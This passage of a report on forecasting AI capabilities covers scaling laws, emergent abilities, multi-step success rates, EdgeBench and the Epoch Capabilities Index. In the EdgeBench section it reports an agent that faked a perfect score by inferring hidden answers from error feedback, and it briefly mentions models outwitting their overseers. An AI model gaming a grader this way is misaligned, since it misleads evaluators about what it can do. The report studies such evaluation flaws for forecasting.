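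"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also looked for the skills directly. If a model uses the same internal procedure to predict two tokens, small changes to its parameters should affect both predictions in similar ways. The paper used this idea to sort 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently into 400 groups. Many of the groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. If the theory is right, group size should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.083. The measured exponent was about −1.24, which is within the paper's error margin of at least 0.2. But the same method gave −1.1 on the parity data, where the true value had been set at −1.4, so the test is too imprecise to lend the theory much support.

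### A worked example with α = 0.083

If the simple version of the theory holds with Pythia's exponent, learning ten times as many skills would cut a model's excess loss by only about 17 percent (10^(−0.083) ≈ 0.83). Halving the excess loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills.

The effect of learning a single skill is too small to see on such a curve. Learning the 10,000th skill removes about 8 millionths (0.083/10,000) of the remaining excess loss. If the excess loss is 0.5, that is a drop of about 0.000004.

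Suppose each skill takes 100,000 parameters, so a model learns the skill at rank 1,000 once it has 100 million parameters and the skill at rank 10,000 once it has a billion. Suppose also that the first skill is knowing a piece of maritime law and the second is a trick for breaking into web servers. If the two swap ranks, the loss curve stays exactly the same, but models learn the hacking trick at 100 million parameters instead of a billion.

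A forecaster could tell the two cases apart by measuring how often the hacking trick helps to predict text. Michaud and colleagues suggest this as a way to forecast capabilities, and under their assumptions the estimate needn't be very precise. With α = 0.083, an error of a factor of three in the frequency changes the model size at which the trick is forecast to appear by a factor of about 2.8. Deciding what to count is harder, because a useful attack probably draws on many skills, and a web page about server security may exercise only some of them.

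### Other explanations of the same curve

A power law in loss doesn't show that a model learns discrete skills. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) models data as points on a grid, with links between neighbouring points that call for the same behaviour. If links are scarce, the points form many separate clusters, whose sizes follow a power law when the number of links is at a critical level. Each cluster then acts like one of Michaud's skills. If links are plentiful, a single giant cluster dominates, and learning means fitting one continuous surface in increasingly fine detail. Loss follows a power law in both cases, but only the first has separate skills, so only there could a forecaster try to work out the order in which they are learned.

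*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for data without mentioning skills. It uses two measurable properties of text: how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. The formula has no adjustable constants and closely matched the curves of language models trained from scratch on two datasets. This is a stricter test than any the quantization model has passed, because that model has to take α from a fitted curve.

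The best quantitative evidence for the skills account comes from training runs that repeat a limited amount of text. The widely used Chinchilla scaling law adds separate terms for model size and data, so it implies that doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models. In the quantization model, a small model gains less because it lacks the capacity for the additional skills. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared the two on 20 combinations of model size and data, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found that larger models did benefit more from additional data. When they fitted the formulas to the smaller datasets and predicted the losses on the largest, the typical error was 0.031 for Chinchilla and 0.015 for a formula that Michaud derived from the skills account.

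A third formula, which also links model size and data and has seven constants, did no better than Chinchilla in this test, so the skills formula has some merit beyond linking the two. But a softened version of the skills formula predicted best, with an error of 0.006, and it uses an extra constant that doesn't follow from the theory of skills.

### The order of learning

The swap in the worked example is possible because the curve doesn't determine the order in which skills are learned. In practice, the order may also differ between models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for treating skills as independent contributions that add up, which ignores how skills depend on one another.

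Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, extend the theory to skills with prerequisites. In their example, computing x^8 directly is hard for a network, but a network that has learned to square a number can apply the squaring three times. They estimate that the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by the share of examples that need it. By this estimate, a skill with a difficulty of 1 that appears in 3 examples per thousand is learned before a more common skill with a difficulty of 2 that appears in 4.

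They tested this on parity tasks like those of Michaud and colleagues. With 64 independent tasks of equal difficulty, the networks learned more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times broader than the drop on the median task. In another experiment, some "child" tasks built on "parent" tasks, and the tasks stayed the same while their relative frequency changed. When child tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as their parents, the networks learned the parents first. When they appeared five times as often, the networks learned most of the children first, apparently by finding direct routes to the answers.

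Minniti and colleagues haven't tested their account on large language models, where skills are much less clear-cut. If it applies to them, developers can change the order in which skills appear by changing the mix of training data. A company that adds a large set of security exercises might make hacking skills appear a model generation earlier, while loss on general text hardly changes.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the quantization model to argue that an architecture able to express more kinds of computation can learn more of the discrete tasks with the same parameters and data. If so, a forecaster who has worked out that a skill appears at a billion parameters would have to revise that figure for each new architecture.

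### Breakthroughs hidden in a training run

Skills can also stay hidden when researchers look at each token separately, because the loss on a token that depends on several skills is itself a sum. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method for separating the parts of this sum. Each training step moves a network's millions of parameters slightly, and the resulting change in a token's loss is the sum of contributions from every direction of movement. Each contribution is roughly the distance moved times the slope of the loss in that direction, plus a correction for curvature. The method picks a few dozen directions in which the overall loss curves most sharply and keeps a running total of each token's loss changes along each one. It then groups tokens whose totals change at the same time.

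In the main example, a network with 9 million parameters learns to add two three-digit numbers. To get each digit of the answer right, it must add the two digits above it and sometimes carry a 1 from the previous column. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered which column a digit belonged to, but not the skill of carrying. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51 percent of the tokens involved one. Splitting the loss by direction raised that highest share to 97 percent. The comparison slightly favors the split-loss method, because sorting the tokens afresh in each direction gives it more chances to produce a group with a very high share of carries.

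They then trained a network with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. The resulting groups of tokens often matched points of grammar, such as the use of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some groups showed sudden changes along one direction while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

In the addition task, 35.5 percent of the groups had what Kangaslahti and colleagues call a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. This figure reflects the timing of changes more than their abruptness. The formula finds the point where a curve accelerates most and counts it as hidden if it comes after the overall loss has levelled off. Even a gentle curve has such a point, so the plotted curves are better evidence of sudden learning than the count. The method also needs frequent snapshots of the network during training, and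 the researchers have applied it only to small models. For now, it can reveal a sudden change within a smooth loss curve only after the change has happened.

### Benchmark curves and task thresholds

Benchmarks add up tasks instead of skills. Suppose a model solves a task only if its general ability is above that task's threshold. The benchmark score at any ability level is then the share of tasks with thresholds below that level, so the curve of score against ability is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds. If 10 of 100 tasks have thresholds between 140 and 145 on some ability scale, the score rises by 10 points over that interval. If most thresholds lie near the middle of the range, the curve is S-shaped, as benchmark curves often are. If tasks give partial credit, the same reasoning applies to points instead of whole tasks.

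In a loss curve, skills that appear more often in the text count for more. Benchmark designers choose the tasks and their weights. If they drop the 20 hardest tasks, the curve reaches its maximum sooner, even though the models haven't changed.

### EdgeBench

*EdgeBench* (2026), published in July by ByteDance's research team Seed, provides the most detailed evidence on how single tasks add up to a benchmark curve. It tracks AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) as they work on a task for at least 12 hours, so its curves plot scores against working time, not model size or release date. The 134 tasks range from software engineering and scientific data analysis to formal proofs and computer games, and took human experts an average of 57 hours each. Five models attempted each task three times. The agents could submit their work for scoring repeatedly, and the researchers tracked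 the best score so far.

Some single-task curves rose steadily, while others had long plateaus, sudden jumps or setbacks. In one task, an agent had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The largest jump came when it stopped revising everything at once and focused on the motion of the two black holes, raising that component's score from 64 to 89.

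The averages over all 134 tasks were very smooth. The researchers fitted them with a log-sigmoid curve, S(t) = S_max/(1 + (t_mid/t)^β), where t is working time, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time when the score reaches half the ceiling, and β is the steepness. The mean R², which would be 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.998 across the five models. The error fell steadily as they averaged over more tasks, from one up to all 134. The curve also fitted each of the six task families and smaller sets of runs that lasted 28 and 72 hours.

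They then fitted the curve to only the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest. For all five models, the typical error was below one point on the 100-point scale. This is a success for forecasting from aggregates, but the test was fairly easy. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five, averaged 48.1 after 6 hours and 51.3 after 12, so predicting no change would have missed its final score by only about three points.

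An average can also hide a large error on one task. While developing the benchmark, the ByteDance team found an agent that had scored a perfect 1.000 on a fluid-dynamics problem without solving it. The agent had made more than 400 submissions and worked out the hidden answers from the errors reported back to it. The best honest attempt they observed scored 0.165. Replacing that score with the false 1.000 would have raised an average over 134 tasks by only 0.6 points out of 100. The team revised or removed the affected tasks.

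The log-sigmoid's close fit doesn't show that it is the correct formula, because three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well. Their typical errors were between 0.398 and 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. The ByteDance team therefore prefers the log-sigmoid on theoretical grounds. A straight line in the logarithm of time fitted much worse, with a typical error of 0.717 points.

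The theory treats a task as a network of small parts, where solving some parts helps the agent solve others. The rate of progress is then proportional to the solved share times the unsolved share, as in an epidemic that spreads from infected to healthy people. In one experiment that supports this theory, Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 on 17 tasks in one continuous 12-hour run, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour attempts, so earlier progress helped later progress.

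A theorem in the appendix states when many such tasks average to a single log-sigmoid as their number grows. It requires that:

- within each task, the help that solved parts give to unsolved parts depends mainly on how much the agent has solved, and little on which parts;
- no few large parts dominate the score in a typical task;
- the tasks begin close to their own theoretical curves;
- nearly all tasks reach their halfway points at about the same time;
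- nearly all tasks progress at about the same speed.

The appendix also explains what happens when these conditions fail. Bottlenecks and chains of prerequisites can produce long plateaus or several separate rises. If tasks have different halfway points, the average can still be S-shaped, but it need not be a log-sigmoid. Suppose one task is 10 percent complete and another is 90 percent complete, so the average is 50 percent. The single-curve formula predicts growth proportional to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The actual average growth is proportional to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or about a third as much.

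These conditions are much stronger than smoothness requires, because an average of many independent jumps at different times is also smooth. The conditions imply that a typical task follows a nearly smooth curve of its own, at nearly the same time as the others. The aggregate would then predict the timing of single tasks quite well, because each would be about half finished at t_mid. One of the rival curves, the log-probit, corresponds to the case of independent jumps, with task difficulties spread along a bell curve in log time. In that case, the aggregate gives only the share of tasks solved by a given time. The log-probit's error was only 0.008 points larger than the log-sigmoid's. A forecaster can't tell from the average curve which case applies, so she has to look at the single tasks, and their varied curves on *EdgeBench* look more like independent jumps.

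Two models with similar overall scores can differ widely within a task family. After 12 hours, GPT-5.4 had an overall score of 39.3 and GLM-5.1 had 37.4. GLM-5.1 scored higher on professional office work (43.5 to 38.8) but much lower on formal mathematics (24.6 to 40.8), although the mathematics family has only 13 tasks. A forecaster who knew only the overall scores would have expected the two models to be about equally good at proving theorems.

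## Defining the onset through scoring rules, thresholds and multi-step tasks

The question "When will an AI model be able to hack a company?" has no single right answer, because it leaves open which company, how often the attack has to work and how much help the model gets. A model might break into an undefended test network in one run out of fifty, after an expert has spent a week setting it up. That model has the capability by one reasonable definition and lacks it by another, and the two onset dates could be years apart even if everyone agrees on every test result. The forecaster therefore has to choose a definition before fitting any curve. The choice also affects how sudden the onset looks, which was the subject of a long dispute about "emergent" abilities.

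### What to fix before fitting a curve

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines an ability by a sequence of models, a distribution of tasks and a scoring rule. Changing any of these changes the ability. To say when a dangerous capability appears, a forecaster also has to fix the success level, the number of attempts, the elicitation (the effort put into getting the model's best performance) and the adversary's resources.

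Even the length of a task is hard to measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything in the outside world. The paper also notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Because the number of steps a model takes partly reflects its mistakes, a forecaster should instead count the steps that the task requires.

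Changing how a model is elicited can move the same model across a threshold. *Odysseys* (2026), a test of agents that use the web, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same 200 hard tasks with different step limits. It completed 44.5 percent of them perfectly within 100 steps, 50.5 percent within 120 and 76.5 percent within 200. If the onset is the first time a model perfectly completes half of the tasks, this model misses the threshold with a limit of 100 steps and reaches it with a limit of 120. The paper estimates that the agent would fail at least 14 percent of the tasks however long it worked.

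The adversary's resources matter for similar reasons. GLM 5.3 built its attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, which a single criminal can afford. If each had cost $10 million, the model would have had the same technical ability, but only governments and a few large organisations could have afforded the attacks. Skill is also a resource, because an expert can help a model that gets stuck when a novice can't. Access to the target matters too, because an attacker with a private copy of the software can practise on it repeatedly, while one on a live network may get only one try before someone notices.

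### The emergence dispute

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores for such an ability stay near random guessing up to some critical scale and then rise well above chance. The paper collects dozens of examples, including GPT-3's jump in arithmetic. LaMDA, a Google model family, made a similar jump at about five times the training compute.

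Wei and colleagues discuss a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with a similar design and roughly eight times the compute. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. They also warned that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better training data, for example, could lower it.

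In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps often come from the scoring rule. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the other digits, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. Steady progress on single digits then looks like this:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
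|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls by the same amount in every row, while the score for whole answers barely moves at first and then climbs steeply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each digit right 20 percent of the time gets about 3 in 10,000 whole answers right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions.

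Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four sizes of GPT-3. When they counted wrong digits instead of whole answers, the apparent jumps in multiplication and addition became smooth improvement. When they asked many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on whole answers. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

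The 92 percent is weaker evidence than it looks if the designers of BIG-Bench used those two rules for most tasks anyway. The GPT-3 experiments are stronger evidence because they change the scoring rule and keep the model's answers the same, but they cover only two arithmetic tasks and four models. Schaeffer and colleagues say they haven't shown that language models can't have emergent abilities, and Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence.

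Later work found jumps that a more lenient scoring rule doesn't remove. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation among them. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps in BIG-Bench. For four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the formula gives a value below the cut-off, despite the 70-point jump between the last two. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on two broad exams by the probability that a model gave to the right answer. This continuous measure also began to improve only once the model's pretraining loss had fallen below a certain point.

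That last result supports emergence, but it is also good news for anyone who forecasts from aggregates. The tipping point is still hard to find before any model has reached it. Wei and colleagues had already run into this problem on six BIG-Bench tasks. Small models' loss on the right answers was improving while their scores were still flat, but they couldn't tell from this at what scale the scores would rise.

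### Onsets that vary by random seed

Almost all of these charts show one training run at each model size. A number called the seed determines a run's random starting parameters and the random order in which it sees its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao (a different Zhao), Qin and colleagues trained small models on addition problems of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't.

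As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model of each size could see a jump or a fairly straight line, depending on the random seeds. The runs still fell into two clusters when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one based on loss, so the scoring rule alone can't explain the clusters.

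They found the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5, after resetting part of its last layer at random and training it further on a mix of news and exam questions. They repeated each setting with 80 random seeds. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mix, some of the models with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored at least the 25 percent expected from guessing. With more than 20 percent exam questions, all 80 models reached that level. The larger version, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached it consistently at 10 percent. This experiment is quite different from training a frontier model, because most of the network was the same in every run and the high-scoring and low-scoring models differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format.

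*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) looked for the onset during training. It used Pythia, the family of open models on which Michaud and colleagues had tested the quanta theory. Pythia includes models trained with ten different seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with copies of each saved throughout training. In the main task, the model is given a sequence followed by the same sequence without its last token, and has to predict that token. Baherwani and colleagues dated the onset to the earliest saved copy that ranked the correct token first.

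At 160 million and at 410 million parameters, all ten models succeeded by the end of training. At smaller sizes, some seeds never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but the onset varied widely between seeds at the same size. In the plotted training run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then shot up between one saved copy of the model and the next. The run lasted 143,000 steps, and for most of it the saved copies are 1,000 steps apart. The probability of a token is a continuous measure, so a strict scoring rule didn't create this jump.

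They also found a likely cause in the model's attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. The jump coincided with several heads switching from diffuse attention to a sharp focus on particular tokens, such as those at the matching place in the first copy of the sequence. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it, the earlier model gained most of the improvement. In separate experiments on artificial data, they lengthened the input to make the relevant tokens harder to find, and with 512 cells in each row of a grid puzzle, the model made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When they steered its attention to the right cells, it began learning almost at once.

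The Pythia models in this study are tiny by current standards, the tasks are elementary, and each onset refers to a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model learned different prompts of one task at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more smoothly than any of the curves they plot, just as aggregation smooths trends at larger scales. Even a "single" capability may combine many smaller units, and whether its onset is sharp depends partly on how narrowly the forecaster defines it.

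If large models behave in the same way, a forecast for a given scale should be a probability, even from someone who knows everything about scaling. Suppose a training run of a certain size has a 30 percent chance of producing a certain skill. One developer's failure at that size is then only weak evidence that the size is insufficient. If three developers each train one such model, the chance that at least one model has the skill is about 66 percent. An onset defined as the first success by any model therefore tends to come earlier as more developers train models, even if none trains a larger one.

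### Tasks with many steps

A break-in usually takes many steps, such as finding a weakness, getting in, obtaining higher privileges and moving to other machines. One failure can end the attack. If a task has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. With 20 steps, raising p from 90 to 99 percent raises overall success from about 12 to about 82 percent.

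The same formula gives the longest task that a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025) write it as H = ln(s)/ln(p), where H is the number of steps. A model with p = 0.99 can complete 69 steps with a 50 percent success rate, but only 10 at 90 percent. The choice of success rate can therefore shift the onset considerably. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that the length of task that models complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a human, has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, the number of steps grew in proportion to task length and the steps were independent, models would first reach 90 percent on a given task about 19 months after first reaching 50 percent.

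Steps are rarely independent, and correlation between them can change these figures greatly. In the extreme case, all 20 steps succeed or fail together, perhaps because everything depends on whether the model has understood the target. Overall success then equals the per-step rate, so it rises from 90 to 99 percent instead of from 12 to 82. In a milder case, a model understands four targets out of five. It succeeds at 99 percent of steps on those and 54 percent on the fifth, so its average per-step rate is still 90 percent. But its overall success rate is about 65 percent, more than five times the 12 percent that the independent formula gives.

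Correlation between steps can change overall success only within limits. The chance that at least one step fails can't exceed the sum of the chances that each step fails. With 20 steps and p = 0.99, this sum is 20 percent, so overall success must lie between 80 and 99 percent, whatever the correlation. With p = 0.9, it can lie anywhere between 0 and 90 percent. A forecaster who doesn't know how the steps are related should therefore be much less certain about the overall success of a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time than of one that does so 99 percent of the time.

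Sinha and colleagues tested how success rates change over a long task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in the main experiment, which had 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant success rate of about 95.5 percent per turn would give a 50 percent chance, so near-perfect accuracy on the first turn was a poor predictor of success over the longer task.

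Part of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation. Even when the model's earlier answers were replaced with correct ones, its accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy further, so mistakes led to more mistakes. Because accuracy declines with length, short tests overstate success on long tasks. If p starts at 99 percent and drops by half a point at each step, a 20-step task succeeds about 30 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent if p stays constant. But if one error already ruins the task, the further errors it causes lower only the average success rate per step, so a forecaster who puts that average into p^n will underestimate how often the whole task succeeds.

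Models that reason before answering didn't make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and they could do far more in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. A forecaster who had fitted a curve to older models that didn't reason first would have missed this change.

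On more realistic tasks, success seems to fall more slowly than predicted by the formula that assumes independent steps. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) tested agents on simulated phone apps and grouped the tasks by the number of steps a person needed. GPT-5 completed 43.6 percent of tasks with up to 5 steps, 31.4 percent of those with 6 to 10 and 14.1 percent of the longest. If typical lengths in the three groups are 4, 8 and 14 steps, the formula fitted to the shortest tasks predicts only 19 percent for the middle group and 5 percent for the longest. This is probably because tasks differ in difficulty, so failures cluster on the hard ones. A different model led in each group, so the ranking on short tasks doesn't settle which model will first complete a long one.

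### Repeated attempts

Retries, by contrast, raise the chance of success. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A success rate of 2 percent, which might look harmless in a safety test, becomes about 87 percent over 100 attempts.

This figure is even more sensitive to correlation between attempts. Suppose the 2 percent is an average over many targets, and the model always succeeds on one target in fifty and never on the rest. Repeated attempts then make no difference, and the figure stays at 2 percent. If the model instead has a 20 percent chance on one target in ten and no chance on the others, 100 attempts raise the figure to only 10 percent. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) represents this correlation by converting the attempts into a smaller number of independent ones.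 For example, if 100 attempts are equivalent to 10 independent ones, a 2 percent success rate per attempt gives an 18 percent chance of at least one success.

Correlation between attempts can also help the attacker. If one of 50 possible weaknesses is real and the agent tries a different one each time, its first attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, but it is certain to succeed by the fiftieth. The task definition should therefore specify whether the agent remembers its failures.

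The spread of difficulty between problems affects the average in the same way as the spread of labour requirements in Houthakker's economy. The chance of failing all k attempts at a single problem shrinks exponentially with k, but the average over problems shrinks more slowly because the hard ones remain. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, nine attempts solve 90 percent of problems on average, compared with 99.8 percent if every problem had a 50 percent success rate. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the general rule that if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(α−1) near zero, the share of unsolved problems falls as k^(−α). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a similar result and its converse, so a power law in retries also implies this spread of very hard problems.

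An evaluator usually has far fewer attempts than the world's users do. If a model fails all 100 of her attempts, she can conclude only that its success rate is below about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A true rate of 0.1 percent is consistent with that result, yet 10,000 independent attempts at that rate would almost certainly include a success. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem by extrapolating from a limited number of samples to estimate success over many attempts. It checked its estimates against 10,000 real attempts per problem, which would be very expensive for a task that takes an agent all day.

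Retries help a real attacker only if failures do him little harm and he can recognise success. Suppose he can also retry individual steps in a 20-step task, each with a 90 percent success rate. One retry per step raises that rate to 99 percent if the two tries are independent, and raises overall success from 12 to 82 percent. A change in the rules of a test can therefore have the same effect as a tenfold cut in the model's error rate per step.

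### Gradual ability and sudden danger

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every jump they examined, forecasters of dangerous capabilities would still have a problem, because much serious harm occurs only when the whole task succeeds. A thief who knows nine of the ten digits of a code can't open the safe. A smoother score would show that he was getting close, but the owner loses money only when the thief has all ten. For harms like this, the all-or-nothing score is the right one.

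From this, some people who worry about advanced AI argue more broadly that while general ability rises steadily, a model can quickly go from sometimes succeeding at something that matters, such as outwitting its human overseers, to reliably succeeding. Their main recent example is coding. Early in 2025, agents made so many cascading errors that they hardly sped up experienced programmers. By the end of the year, agents could do much of the work of software development, although each new model was only a modest improvement on the previous one. Chess programs also improved steadily for decades, but went from usually losing to grandmasters to usually beating them within about ten years.

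The formula for many steps supports the argument. When the success rate per step, p, rises from 98 to 99 percent, someone who checks each step hardly notices, but the length of task that the model completes half the time doubles, from 34 steps to 69. The coding example is weaker evidence because "much of the work" isn't a fixed success level on a fixed task. The argument sometimes includes the further claim that several dangerous skills will arrive close together because they all depend on general intelligence. Steep curves alone don't establish this, because it also depends on how widely the skills' thresholds are spread.

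The main reply is that a steep function of a smooth variable can still be forecast if the function is known. Chess is an example. In the standard rating system, a player who is d points ahead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A program that gains 50 points a year on a grandmaster takes about 15 years to go from an expected score of 10 percent to one of 90 percent. Its chance of winning a 21-game match, ignoring draws, rises from 10 to 90 percent in under four years. The second change is much more sudden, but anyone who knew the rating trend could have predicted both changes years in advance.

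*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar function for language models, building on Schaeffer and colleagues. If an answer needs T tokens and the model's avoidable loss on each is L, the chance of a fully correct answer is about e^(−L·T). Since L falls as a power of training compute, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale of compute. With the constants of the Chinchilla scaling law, halving a small error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute. Going from 12 to 82 percent accuracy would take about four million times as much, so the formula predicts a gradual rise. Models have improved much faster than that on many long tasks, partly because developers also use better algorithms, reinforcement learning and reasoning. The curve can therefore be steep or shallow depending on what the forecaster plots it against, and a formula based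 on pretraining compute alone can give a date that is far too late.

The reply is sound, but it requires the forecaster to have a smooth measure of the particular skill, and to know the function that links it to success and the value at which success begins. Small errors in the skill measure can become large errors in the forecast. If she expects a per-step success rate of 97 percent, give or take two points, her forecast for a 20-step task ranges from 36 to 82 percent. If the error rate per step halves every year, the same uncertainty amounts to 2.3 years. Chess players had a rating system based on a huge number of games against the opponents that mattered, but nobody has anything comparable for most dangerous capabilities.

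### A checklist for onset questions

A forecaster can test whether an onset question is well posed by trying to answer the following:

- What exactly is the task, where does it start and end, and how many steps does it require? Finding a software flaw and turning it into a working attack, for example, need separate questions.
- Which models count? The first success by any developer's model, released or not, will come earlier than the first success by a particular company's public model.
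- What counts as success in one run? If the harm is all-or-nothing, the main score should be too, but testers should also record partial progress, because it can rise before the main score does.
- How often must the model succeed, and over how many runs? A model with a true success rate of 30 percent has a 15 percent chance of succeeding in at least 5 of 10 runs, so if testers try many models, one may well pass by luck.
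- How many attempts make up a run, can the agent learn from its failures, and can it tell when it has succeeded?
- What tools, prompts, computing time and human help does the model get?
- What money, skill and access does the adversary have, and is anyone defending the target?
- Which event fixes the date: the training of the model, its release, or the test that it passed?

The question "When will an AI model be able to hack a company?" might then become "On what date will testers first report that a publicly available model took full control of a specified test network in at least 50 of 100 separate runs?" The network would have 20 machines and no defenders. In each run, the model would have standard hacking tools, $1,000 of computing and no human help after the first instruction.

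## When an aggregate score can date a single capability

Once a forecaster has a precise onset question, the simplest way to answer it is to extend a line. She estimates the general capability score at which models begin to succeed at the task, measures how far the best current model is below it, and divides the gap by the yearly growth of the best score. The result is a reliable date if five conditions hold:

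- One general ability explains most of the differences between models.
- Different families of models acquire tasks in nearly the same order.
- The forecaster can estimate the target's threshold from models that are still too weak to reach it.
- Changes in training data and methods don't move the thresholds.
- Nobody trains a model specially for the target.

None of these holds perfectly, so what matters is how many months of error each failure adds.

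### The ECI formula

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the obvious score to use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives its formula:

predicted score = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b])

C_m is the capability of model m, or its ECI. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b on the same scale, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ECI equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates C_m, D_b and α_b from the known scores. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, these scores cover 59 benchmarks and yield an ECI for 264 models. The best ECI has risen steadily over time, which the formula does not assume because it contains no dates or computing budgets.

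The slope reflects how widely a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model family must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

If every question has a sharp threshold, the formula implies that the thresholds have a standard deviation of about 1.8/α. That is 9 points for ARC-AGI and 23 for WeirdML. A forecaster who knows only that her target resembles a typical WeirdML question therefore can't place its threshold more precisely than 145 ± 23, even if she knows the benchmark's curve exactly. (If success on single questions rises gradually, the slope reflects that too, and the thresholds are closer together.)

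The same formula works for a single task if the score is the share of runs that succeed. Models then reach a success rate of s at an ECI of D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α. With a slope α of 0.21, reaching 90 percent takes an ECI about 10.5 points higher than reaching 50 percent.

### One general ability

The evidence for a general ability is strong. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the scores of 96 model configurations (each one model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort) on twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and one weighted sum of the twelve scores captured 79.4 percent of their variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75 percent of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks. These two results aren't independent, because both use scores from the testing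 company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses a different and less complete set of scores, puts the share at about half.

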